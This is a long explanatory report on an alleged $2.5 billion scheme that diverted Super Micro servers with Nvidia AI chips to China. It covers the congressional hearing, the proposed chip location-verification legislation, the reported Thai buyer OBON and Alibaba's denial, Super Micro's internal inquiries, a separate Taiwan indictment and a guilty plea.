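André Carson, the Indiana Democrat who opened the hearing with Moolenaar, devoted one sentence to the case. He agreed that the government should enforce its export laws but spent more time on immigration limits and cuts to research funding. According to his office's *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*, he feared that in ten years the United States might have fewer technologies that China wanted to take.

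Moolenaar and Alperovitch both described the smuggling as something that China does. According to the Justice Department, the organisers were salesmen, brokers and executives of a Southeast Asian company, and they wanted to increase sales. Customers in China created the demand, but in its announcements the department does not accuse the Chinese government of directing the scheme.

The House Select Committee on China published its report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) the same day. The committee concluded that Chinese companies lawfully buy large numbers of advanced AI chips and use "sophisticated smuggling networks" to get the restricted ones. Moolenaar told the hearing that estimates of the smuggled total ranged from tens of thousands of chips to several hundred thousand. If Company-1 bought 40,000 to 67,000 chips and most of them reached China, they could make up nearly all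 of the total under the lowest estimates, or a modest part of it under the highest.

### What Moolenaar said

*Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026), the prepared text that the House Select Committee on China put online, describes a $2.5 billion case "which would be the largest export control violation in U.S. history". The words "would be" allow for the fact that prosecutors may fail to prove the case. The Indian news agency IANS dropped them in a report carried by the Lokmat Times, writing that Moolenaar had called the case "the largest export control violation in US history".

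Moolenaar may have departed from his script, as politicians often do, and left out the condition. But the agency's quotation begins just after "would be", so the reporter may have left it out instead. The same report misspells Liaw's name as "Liu", so its other details may also be unreliable. The committee's video of the hearing would show whether Moolenaar included the condition.

The prepared text also contains a mistake. After naming Liaw, Moolenaar wrote that "he and his alleged conspirator used a hair dryer" to move serial-number labels onto fake boxes. Prosecutors say that Sun and Broker-1 did this. The technology site The Stack had made a similar mistake in a headline, which said a "Super Micro exec" used the hair dryer. The mistake is unfair to Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and does not appear in the two stills that made this evidence memorable.

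### Larger than what?

Moolenaar did not explain what he meant by "largest". Two months earlier, Bill Huizenga, also a Michigan Republican, had made a similar claim about a different case. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) records his speech of February 24. In 2024, he said, the Chinese company Huawei smuggled enough components from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its most advanced AI chips. He called this "the worst violation of export controls in American history" and complained that the government had yet to announce a penalty. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, is thought to have placed the orders.

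The table compares the Super Micro case with this one, two older cases that ended in large penalties, and other recent prosecutions over AI chips. The number of chips in the Super Micro case is an estimate based on server prices.

| Case | Goods | Value | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | 8,000 to 67,000 AI chips | $510 million to $2.5 billion | None yet | One guilty plea; Liaw's trial due in March 2027 |
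| TSMC and Huawei | Parts for the equivalent of 1.5 million AI chips | About $500 million, by one rumour | None by February 2026 | Unresolved in February 2026 |
| Seagate and Huawei | 7.4 million hard drives | $1.1 billion | $300 million | Settled in 2023 |
| ZTE and Iran | Telecoms equipment | $32 million | About $1.9 billion paid | Guilty plea in 2017, new settlement in 2018 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers, 600 with controlled chips | $170 million | None yet | Charged in March 2026; never shipped |
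| Operation Gatekeeper | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million, including attempts | Not included here | Main defendant pleaded guilty in 2025 |
| Ho and three others, Florida | 400 A100 chips | $3.89 million received from China | Not included here | Charged in November 2025 |

Moolenaar's claim is strongest when violations are measured by the value of the goods, but it still depends on how much of Company-1's $2.5 billion in spending was on servers that reached China. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without a licence in 2020 and 2021. The Super Micro case exceeds that if more than about 44% of Company-1's purchases by value went to China. This is quite plausible, because prosecutors say that $510 million of servers went there in about three weeks. But if they can prove only the $510 million, Seagate's violation was more than twice as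 large.

A bigger case may follow. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that US officials suspect it also smuggled some into China. The $2.5 billion figure also measures purchases, so by that measure Megaspeed is the larger customer under suspicion. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). But *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1. Renting chips to Chinese companies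 over the internet was generally legal until that month, so any unlawful part of Megaspeed's business may be much smaller than $4.6 billion.

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, clearly holds the record for export-control penalties. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to sending about $32 million of American goods to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. A year later the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and made it pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow. Banks have paid more for breaking sanctions, but they were punished for moving money rather than exporting goods. The Super Micro case had produced no penalty when Moolenaar spoke, and none of the three defendants could pay anything like ZTE's. A civil penalty on Super Micro could exceed ZTE's, but only if BIS showed that the company was liable for well over $510 million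 of servers.

Penalties are a poor guide to how much a company exported because they also reflect lying, obstruction and how much the offender can afford. ZTE's penalty was around sixty times the value of the goods in its guilty plea.

By number of chips, the TSMC case is much larger. If Huizenga was thinking of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, each one performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second against the H100's 989 trillion. In terms of H100s:

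1,500,000 × 780 ÷ 989 ≈ 1.2 million

Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought at most 67,000 H100s, or 40,000 B200s with about the processing power of 91,000 H100s. TSMC's parts would therefore have given Huawei about thirteen times as much computing power as all of Company-1's purchases could provide. Huawei still had to assemble the parts and find enough memory for them, but even if it finished only a tenth of the chips, they would have more total computing power than the servers.

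SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, passed on a rumour in 2025 that the TSMC parts cost about $500 million, almost the same as the American-assembled servers of spring 2025. Unfinished chips cost far less than complete servers, whose price includes Nvidia's profit, so a ranking by value puts the Super Micro case higher.

Harm to national security is the most important measure and the hardest to apply, because it depends on who used the equipment and for what. Huizenga put TSMC first, arguing that it was unclear whether Huawei had made any AI chips without the smuggled stockpile. If he is right, that case supported a whole Chinese industry, while the servers gave some Chinese companies chips, some of which the government is now considering licensing. The servers had the advantage of being ready to use. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's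 AI computing power, so smuggling as a whole matters a great deal, even if no single scheme does.

Older cases also show that the price of an illegal export doesn't necessarily reflect the harm it does. In 2007 the American company ITT pleaded guilty to illegally sending technical data about military night-vision equipment to China and other countries. The data had little value as a shipment, but prosecutors said that its release threatened an advantage that US soldiers relied on at night.

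Among the prosecutions over AI chips announced by the time of the hearing, the Super Micro case was the largest by value. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas businessman and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and received more than $50 million from China to pay for them, according to Alperovitch. In the Super Micro case, the $510 million alone is more than three times as much. The Florida case is far smaller. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used a company named Janford Realtor, which never dealt in property, to send 400 A100s to China. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s.

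The case against Zheng, Kelly and English suggests why the Super Micro scheme could grow so much larger. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a $170 million order that English placed in the name of a Thai company, paying more than $20 million up front. When he asked the seller to copy his partners into emails about its compliance review, the seller replied that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among them, and that one partner's firm was in China. The deal collapsed. In the Super Micro scheme, a co-founder and a manager of the seller allegedly helped Company-1 with such questions.

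In claiming a record, Moolenaar also treated many shipments as one violation. Each unlicensed export can be a separate offence, as in the Florida indictment, so he was comparing schemes rather than single violations. He was also comparing an accusation with cases that had ended in admissions or settlements, since none of the three defendants had admitted anything as of April 16, 2026. He was therefore right to say "would be", but he should have made the claim conditional on prosecutors proving both that servers were diverted and that those servers were worth more than $1.1 billion.

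### The Chip Security Act

The Super Micro case gave Congress a much bigger example for a bill that was already nearly a year old. Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Moolenaar and six other members of both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored a matching bill in the Senate. As introduced, it would have required location checks for the most advanced AI chips and made chipmakers report credible signs of diversion, according to the House China Select Committee. It would also have made the Commerce Department study further safeguards. In November 2025 Moolenaar cited the Florida case, which involved 400 chips, or enough to fill 50 servers, as a reason to pass the bill.

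On March 20, 2026, the day after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, Cotton and Huizenga asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to begin some of the bill's measures without waiting for Congress. Their letter cited the indictment, according to *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. Six days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. The China committee recommended four other bills on the day of its hearing, although Alperovitch endorsed this one there.

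For a location check, a computer at a known place can send a chip a random number to sign with its secret key, as an inspector could in a warehouse, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the computer is in Singapore and the customer says its servers are just across the border in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Forwarding the question from Malaysia to the real server in China would not help, because the detour takes too long.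 The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, and a slow reply may only mean a bad connection.

Such a check would have made the alleged Company-1 scheme much harder to hide. Dummy servers would not reply. Real servers left switched off in their boxes would not reply either, but a customer that had bought thousands of them and never switched any on would have attracted attention well before August 2025. Someone would still have had to act on the missing replies, which is why Alperovitch called the bill an "investigative tool". He also stressed that it would not let anyone disable a chip remotely.

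BIS would need staff to follow up on the warnings. Huizenga complained in February that the administration had requested a 77% increase in the bureau's budget, mostly for enforcement, and that the Senate had agreed to only 23%.

### Objections to the location checks

Nvidia's main public objection concerned security. In an August 2025 company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, chief security officer David Reber argued that hidden controls in chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He had some reason to worry about trust, because the Chinese internet regulator had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

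Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against the check described above, which only verifies a chip's identity and measures how long the chip takes to respond. Nvidia also seems to have doubted the objection that tracking could not work. It told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, that the requirements were technically feasible, according to a report in MIT Technology Review that Newsroom America summarised in November 2026. On November 30 the company announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The US government can use the software's records to audit where the chips are, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

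The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to keep chip controls out of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because he feared they would harm the American AI chip industry. The bill is a convenient way to enact chip controls because Congress passes it every year, but members who dislike the controls have to accept them or vote against the whole package.

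Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the March 2026 version does not require electronic location checks. The Commerce Department may choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's premises. Because the bill requires "reliable verification", the department would have to justify relying on such audits. But Company-1 allegedly used dummy servers to pass this kind of check in August 2025. Rehman wants inspections to come at random or with very little notice, and the alleged events of that August support this recommendation.

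Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a security method, and the committee's version gives it a year. The study of better methods would take up to two years, and the department "may" require them during the two years after that. The strongest protections could therefore arrive four years after the bill becomes law, or the department could choose not to require them at all.

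### The other bills and their status in December 2026

Supporters also used the case to argue for bills that have less to do with smuggling. On the day of the hearing, the advocacy group FDD Action held a briefing that linked the indictment to a set of export control bills, including the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) refers to "more than $2.5 billion in diverted Nvidia servers", which counts every purchase as diverted. The case is weak evidence for the MATCH Act because it involves finished servers, not chipmaking machines.

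The China committee recommended the MATCH Act and three others. The SCALE Act would tie the limits on chip exports to China's own production capacity, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict cloud access in the same way as exports. The AI Overwatch Act would tighten control over sales of advanced chips to China. The version congressional leaders were considering in December would, according to Faisal, ban sales of Blackwell-class chips such as the B200 for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The ban would stop the government from approving those sales, but the defendants in this case allegedly never asked for approval.

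The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is more relevant. It would pay people who tell BIS about illegal exports, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. A reward might have persuaded a warehouse worker or someone at the logistics firm to report the alleged scheme. Alperovitch also asked for heavier use of civil penalties, which could matter to a company like Super Micro.

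Supporters spent the summer trying to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. In June, Huizenga (2026) drafted an amendment that would have the Commerce Department look for ways to detect chips that had been illegally "accessed" as well as diverted. By mid-July, the Senate's version was likely to include the Chip Security, MATCH and AI Overwatch Acts, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. The Chinese government called the plan a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

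Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. He first signalled his support for the measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day his committee questioned Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive in November. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang told him, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of such diversion.

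As of December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to put the three bills into the defence package but had not released its text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it. If it became law that month with the deadlines of the March version, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to require the first location or inventory checks. The checks would apply to chips exported from then on, not to servers already in China.

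## Reported buyers, company inquiries and a separate Taiwan case, May to August 2026

On May 8, 2026, three weeks after the House hearing, Bloomberg reported the names of two parties that prosecutors had left anonymous. In *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, Hawkins and Lindberg reported that Company-1 is OBON Corp. of Bangkok and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers for the servers OBON bought. They attributed both claims to anonymous people familiar with the matter.

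The prosecutors in Manhattan and BIS declined to comment, and neither had publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of anything. But Justice Department policy discourages prosecutors from naming people and companies they have not charged, so they would probably have written "Company-1" even if they had strong evidence against the firm.

### OBON and the import records

OBON was little known outside the technology business. It registered as a company in June 2018 with capital of 100 million baht (about $3 million) and a single director, according to Thairath Online's *Thai Company Linked to Smuggling Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Its stated business is the wholesale, import and export of computers and parts. The $3 million does not rule out $2.5 billion of purchases, because a company can handle large orders with little registered capital if its customers pay in advance. But Company-1 had allegedly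 told Super Micro that it was the end user, and a wholesaler normally resells what it buys.

Bloomberg's reporters could not reach OBON. Its published phone number no longer worked, and nobody answered an email. At its official address, a building staff member confirmed that OBON employees worked there but would not let the reporter in. The Wire China calls Company-1 a "front company". If Company-1 is OBON, that label may be too simple, because OBON had existed for years, had employees and had announced at least one real project, a small data centre in Bangkok.

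The best public support for the identification is import records compiled by Big Trade Data, a commercial service. OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused shipments. They recovered in 2025, climbed steeply in April and May, and slowed again before the August 2025 audit.

The April and May peak is the weaker evidence for this match, because every buyer of AI chips in Thailand had a reason to import them before the worldwide licence rule was due to apply in mid-May. The drop in October 2024 is more useful, since Super Micro's pause affected Company-1 in particular and was not public at the time. But Nvidia was then changing chip generations, so other importers may have bought less too. Bloomberg gives no figures for other Thai companies, and no total for OBON that readers could compare with $2.5 billion.

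The records also cover only what entered Thailand. They make it more likely that OBON is Company-1, but they can't show that the servers left for China or who received them there. The claim about Alibaba comes only from the unnamed sources, who did not say publicly how many servers it supposedly got.

Some later accounts overstated Bloomberg's report. The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) attributed the suspicion to "US prosecutors", although Bloomberg had not said that its sources were prosecutors or knew what prosecutors believed. Thairath Online described the auditor's entertainment at Company-1's expense as "bribing inspectors". It also wrote that US authorities had begun investigating Nvidia, but Bloomberg had said only that the affair raised questions about Nvidia's checks on its customers.

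### The connection to Siam AI

The report drew much attention in Thailand because of OBON's link to Siam AI, a cloud company central to the country's plans to run AI domestically. In a May 2024 press release, OBON described its small data centre as the way to launch Siam AI's cloud service. Siam AI, a separate company since about January 2024, became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. It hosted Jensen Huang at an event in Bangkok in December 2024.

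Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, is a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra and used to run OBON. He told Bloomberg he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI, so he could not comment on the suspicions about OBON. He said Siam AI "is not involved in this" and imports chips for its own use. On May 9 the company issued a formal denial, which MGR Online's *Siam AI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China* reported, and said it followed US export and re-export rules. It also told Bloomberg it did not share an office with OBON, though the lobby directory at OBON's official address listed Siam AI as an occupant. It did not explain what relationship, if any, the two companies still had.

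If OBON is Company-1, Ratanaphon's answer still leaves a short overlap between his time there and some of its large purchases. OBON's press release still described him as chief executive in May 2024, in the middle of the quarter in which Company-1 spent $99.7 million with Super Micro. The overlap is not evidence that he knew of any plan to send servers to China, and no authority has accused him or Siam AI of wrongdoing.

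The relationship could also help OBON. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several companies that had supplied AI servers to Siam AI in Thailand. If any of those were Super Micro machines that OBON bought in 2024 or 2025, part of the $2.5 billion in servers stayed in Thailand with a customer that generally needed no licence. But OBON would not have been their end user either, so any declaration that it was would have been false even though the sale was allowed.

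### Alibaba's denial

Alibaba's denial became broader within a day or so. In the first version of Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson said that the company had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or any brokers mentioned in the indictment, and no involvement in smuggling. The spokesperson did not directly answer whether Alibaba used, or had ever used, banned Nvidia chips in China. In an updated version, the spokesperson denied that the company used, or had ever used, banned Nvidia chips "at our data centers". Alibaba also gave this denial to Reuters, as Parashuraman reported.

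The first statement could be true even if Alibaba bought the servers from another dealer further down the chain. The second is harder to reconcile with the sources' account, though both could be true if the servers went to a data centre that Alibaba rented from someone else. The denial refers to "our" data centres, but the spokesperson may not have chosen that word so carefully. Neither side has published a document that would settle the question.

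Technical evidence about Alibaba's models might not settle the question either. Bloomberg describes Alibaba as one of the Chinese companies known to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026, so training a model on B200s would not prove that Alibaba had obtained smuggled ones.

The update reports that Ruei-Tsang Chang pleaded not guilty, which is probably wrong. In the first version, Hawkins and Lindberg described him as not in custody, and Constantin reported in October that he had still not appeared in court.

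### What the authorities have done since

US prosecutors had not charged OBON or Alibaba when the report appeared, and no charge against either seems to have become public by early December 2026. If Company-1 is OBON, the hold BIS requested in August 2025 is the only known US measure aimed at the firm.

The US government has instead acted against the route through Thailand. Bloomberg counted three times when it had planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand, including a draft rule to address smuggling, but adopted none. The November 2026 rule imposed such controls. Thailand Business News' *Washington’s New AI Chip Mandate Tests Thailand’s Tech Ambitions* (2026) describes it as a requirement for shipments to Thailand and several other countries, so it applies to honest Thai buyers as much as to OBON.

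A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment on the report, and no Thai case against OBON appears to have followed. Thailand introduced its own controls on exports and re-exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, though there is no sign that this case prompted them. According to PwC Thailand's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026), the procedures took effect on June 30, but the first licensing requirement covers only nuclear-related items. It would not apply to an AI server shipped from Bangkok to China.

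### The 2024 review of export transactions

Super Micro would not talk to Bloomberg about its relationship with OBON. By then, its directors had been looking into the sales to Company-1 for a month. This was the company's second internal inquiry involving exports in two years.

The earlier review was already under way when Ernst & Young, the company's auditor, resigned in October 2024. Susie Giordano, a board member, led the review, which covered the company's accounts and eleven export transactions. Gerut reports that it found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion.

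If the indictment is right, a very large diversion was under way at the time. Company-1 was already one of Super Micro's most profitable customers, Liaw sat on the board, and the compliance team paused Company-1's shipments while the review was running. The review could still have been correct about the eleven transactions it examined. Neither Super Micro nor the press has said whether any of them involved Company-1. If none did, the reviewers may have had no reason to open Company-1's files. If some did, the reviewers may have seen the same false leases and end-user records that allegedly deceived the compliance staff.

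Super Micro's shares rose by as much as 22.5% when it announced the result on December 2, according to Fortune (2024). But the reviewers had recommended appointing a new chief financial officer, a new chief compliance officer and a new general counsel. The company said it had begun looking for a successor to David Weigand, the finance chief, who had also been responsible for compliance. Weigand was still finance chief 20 months later. In March 2026, after the indictment, the company appointed an acting chief compliance officer.

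### The directors' investigation of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that its independent directors were investigating the events in the indictment. Scott Angel, the lead independent director and a former audit partner at Deloitte, ran the inquiry with Tally Liu, who chairs the board's audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consulting firm AlixPartners to examine the accounts.

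On an earnings call in early May, Charles Liang told investors that nobody at Super Micro had taken part except the people named in the indictment. The investigators did not report their findings until three months later.

Supermicro (2026) announced on August 20 that the investigators had reviewed the transactions described in the indictment and those of "a selection of other customers" who bought restricted products. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, or of any actual diversion by the company. They also did not find that Super Micro had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations".

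The word "current" excludes Liaw and anyone else who had left the company by August. The finding about direct sales does not contradict the indictment, because prosecutors allege that Super Micro sold indirectly, through Company-1, to buyers whose identity the defendants hid.

The investigators also found no reason to distrust the company's past financial statements because of potential diversion. That is plausible for total revenue, since Company-1 paid for the servers and the sales were the same size even if the servers then went to China. The finding does less to answer shareholders who complain that Super Micro told them only about 1% of its revenue came from China. Investors could have been misinformed about where the business came from even if the totals were sound.

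Super Micro did not say how many employees in sales, technical support and business development it had disciplined or dismissed after the inquiry. The compliance staff were not among them, and the company wrote that they had acted "in good faith". That fits its account of them as victims, though one of them allegedly accepted Company-1's hospitality during the August 2025 audit. The dismissals suggest that the trouble in the sales department went beyond the two employees prosecutors charged. They do not prove Liang's statement in May wrong, since an employee can break a sales policy without knowing about a smuggling scheme.

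Gerut criticised the company for giving "scant details". Super Micro did not name Liaw or mention the grand jury subpoena it received in June or the detention of some of its staff in Taiwan in July. It referred only to "ongoing investigations" by government authorities. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here". The directors adopted all the investigators' recommendations on export compliance but did not publish them, so customers and shareholders cannot tell whether the company now tests servers when it audits them or still counts labels.

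The company had reasons to say little. Shareholders were suing it, and their lawyers would have used any admission. A detailed account of who approved what could also have exposed witnesses in the criminal case to pressure. But outsiders cannot learn from the announcement who lifted the holds on Company-1, or on what grounds. Gerut's headline describes the investigation as "clearing" the chief executive, which is somewhat stronger than the company's claim that it had found no evidence against current managers. The two directors who led the inquiry sit on the board with Liang and his wife, and Super Micro was paying the inquiry's lawyers. None of this makes the findings false, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

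### The two subpoenas

A federal grand jury in Manhattan subpoenaed Super Micro for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment. Liaw's lawyer disclosed the subpoena in court on June 10 and argued that the company's response might help the defence, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. The judge moved the trial to March 2027.

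A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether prosecutors have enough evidence to bring charges. It can issue a subpoena ordering a company to hand over records, which does not make the company a suspect. A grand jury had already indicted the three men in March, before the June subpoena. In the Simels case of 1985, the federal appeals court that covers Manhattan held that prosecutors may not use a grand jury mainly to prepare for trial on charges they have already brought. The subpoena therefore suggests that prosecutors were considering further charges against the same men or against others, who could include Super Micro, its employees, the brokers or executives of Company-1.

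The SEC, the stock market regulator, also subpoenaed the company and asked for documents about customers, including the one at the centre of the indictment, according to Gerut. The SEC cannot bring criminal charges. It usually looks at whether a company told investors the truth, so it may be examining what Super Micro disclosed about its sales to China and the risks of breaking export law. It has not said so, and many SEC inquiries end without any action. Super Micro settled its accounting case with the SEC in 2020, and a second finding of misleading disclosure could be expensive even if prosecutors never charge the company.

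### The Taiwan indictment

Super Micro's August announcement left out the detentions in Taiwan, which belonged to a different case. At the start of July, a court there detained two Super Micro employees and an executive of Albatron Technology, a Taiwanese distributor of its servers, according to Stanciuc's *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (2026). Gerut writes that the authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning, so investigators may have questioned four and asked the court to hold two.

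On August 24, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants, while Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports nine. The ninth is probably a businessman named Ho, whom prosecutors charged in a related case with writing false invoices to hide where some of the money went. The other eight include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, and the chief executive of Albatron. The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, is not the Ruei-Tsang Chang of the US case, who worked for Super Micro. Prosecutors say another man, who ran the company that bought the servers, is still at large.

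That company was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server dealer. Prosecutors say it wanted to resell servers with Nvidia's B300, a more powerful chip in the same family as the B200. Nvidia and Super Micro sold these servers only to buyers on an approved list, who had to prove who would use them and promise not to resell them. For larger orders, staff from both companies had to inspect the site where the servers would run.

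Prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger got onto the list. The company ordered 130 servers through Albatron and declared that it would run them in Taiwan, in space rented from a data-centre company called Chief Telecom. At about 14 kilowatts each, the servers would draw nearly 2 megawatts. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom had too little power and bandwidth for them, and hid this. The Nvidia manager then allegedly told his company that the required checks had taken place and asked it to approve the order. Super Micro agreed to the sale.

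The servers moved in three transactions:

| Transaction | Servers | What allegedly happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Went to a Chinese buyer after the original customer could not pay |
| Second | 64 | Went to Chinese buyers |
| Third | 64 | 8 went to China through Japan and Hong Kong; the authorities seized 56 in Taiwan |

Chinese buyers therefore received 74 of the 130 servers, or about 590 chips if each server held eight. Fifty of the 66 servers in the first two transactions went through Indonesia. One of the two Super Micro managers allegedly knew that the second sale was illegal and agreed to share the proceeds with the other.

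Prosecutors say the fugitive from Flying Tiger made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 on each. A B300 server cost about $500,000, so this is probably his profit rather than the full price. If so, the Chinese buyers paid over 50% more than a lawful customer would. The brokers in the US case may have earned similar margins, but US prosecutors have published no figures for them.

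### Why the two cases are separate

The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve Super Micro servers, Chinese buyers and employees of Super Micro's Taiwan office who allegedly helped a customer pass the company's checks. In both, the customer falsely claimed to have data-centre space, and some of the servers went through Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware quotes a DIGITIMES report that the compliance system in the Taiwan case was "defeated from the inside", and US prosecutors allege much the same in their case.

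The two cases involve different buyers, defendants and chips, as far as the published accounts show. Nobody has linked Flying Tiger to Company-1, or accused Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang or Sun of any part in Flying Tiger's orders. By the estimate based on server prices, Company-1 sent at least 1,000 servers to China in three weeks of 2025, well over ten times as many as Flying Tiger delivered in all. The 130 servers don't belong in the $2.5 billion total because they were a separate sale to a different customer, and 56 of them never left Taiwan.

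The charges also differ. The US defendants face charges of conspiring to violate American export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the government. The Keelung prosecutors charged the eight men with forgery and breach of trust, which centres on betraying an employer or client. They brought additional securities charges against Ho, Albatron's chief executive and one of the Super Micro managers, because the false invoices allegedly cost Albatron, a listed company, about NT$39 million ($1.2 million). A conviction in Taiwan would not show that Liaw or anyone else had violated US export law.

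The Taiwan case is more relevant to Super Micro than to Liaw. The company has blamed the US case on a few individuals, but prosecutors in a second country have now accused two more of its sales managers of helping to divert servers. If the accusations are true, Liaw's influence as a co-founder cannot fully explain the diversion, because the Taiwan managers allegedly got servers past the company's checks without him. The problem would look more general, stemming from the rewards for selling scarce chips and the company's reliance on salesmen to vouch for their own customers. Nvidia is in a similar position, since one of its managers allegedly vouched for checks that would have exposed the buyer.

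Super Micro published its directors' findings seven weeks after the detentions and four days before the Taiwan indictment. It did not say whether Flying Tiger was one of the other customers whose transactions the investigators examined, or whether the staff it dismissed included the two sales managers.

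## The guilty plea of October 2026 and the trial set for March 2027

Judge Ramos had set Liaw's trial for November 2, 2026, but at a hearing on June 10 he moved it to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents "material to the defense", as Rubenfeld reported.

The argument depends on who holds the documents. Under the federal rules of criminal procedure, prosecutors must let a defendant inspect papers in their possession that are material to preparing his defence, and under Brady v. Maryland (1963) they must hand over evidence that favours him. Neither duty covers files that only Super Micro has. Liaw could subpoena the company himself, but under the Supreme Court's test in United States v. Nixon (1974) he would have to specify relevant, admissible documents in advance, which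 is difficult for someone who no longer works there. Once Super Micro hands the documents to the grand jury, prosecutors have them and Liaw's lawyers can ask to see them.

The documents might help Liaw by showing who else approved Company-1's orders, or that Chang kept the leases from him. But they could also contain warnings that compliance staff sent to Liaw. His lawyer said only that the response could help, and probably didn't yet know what was in it.

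Liaw may never see what his former colleagues told Munger, Tolles & Olson, the law firm that worked on the directors' inquiry. The Supreme Court held in Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981) that a company can keep such interviews confidential, and Super Micro has little reason to share them with Liaw, whom it accuses of deceiving it.

### Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on Thursday, October 8, less than four weeks before the original trial date. The plea became public the next day through newly unsealed court documents, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion scheme*. Super Micro's shares, which had lost a third of their value the day after the arrests, fell only slightly in late trading.

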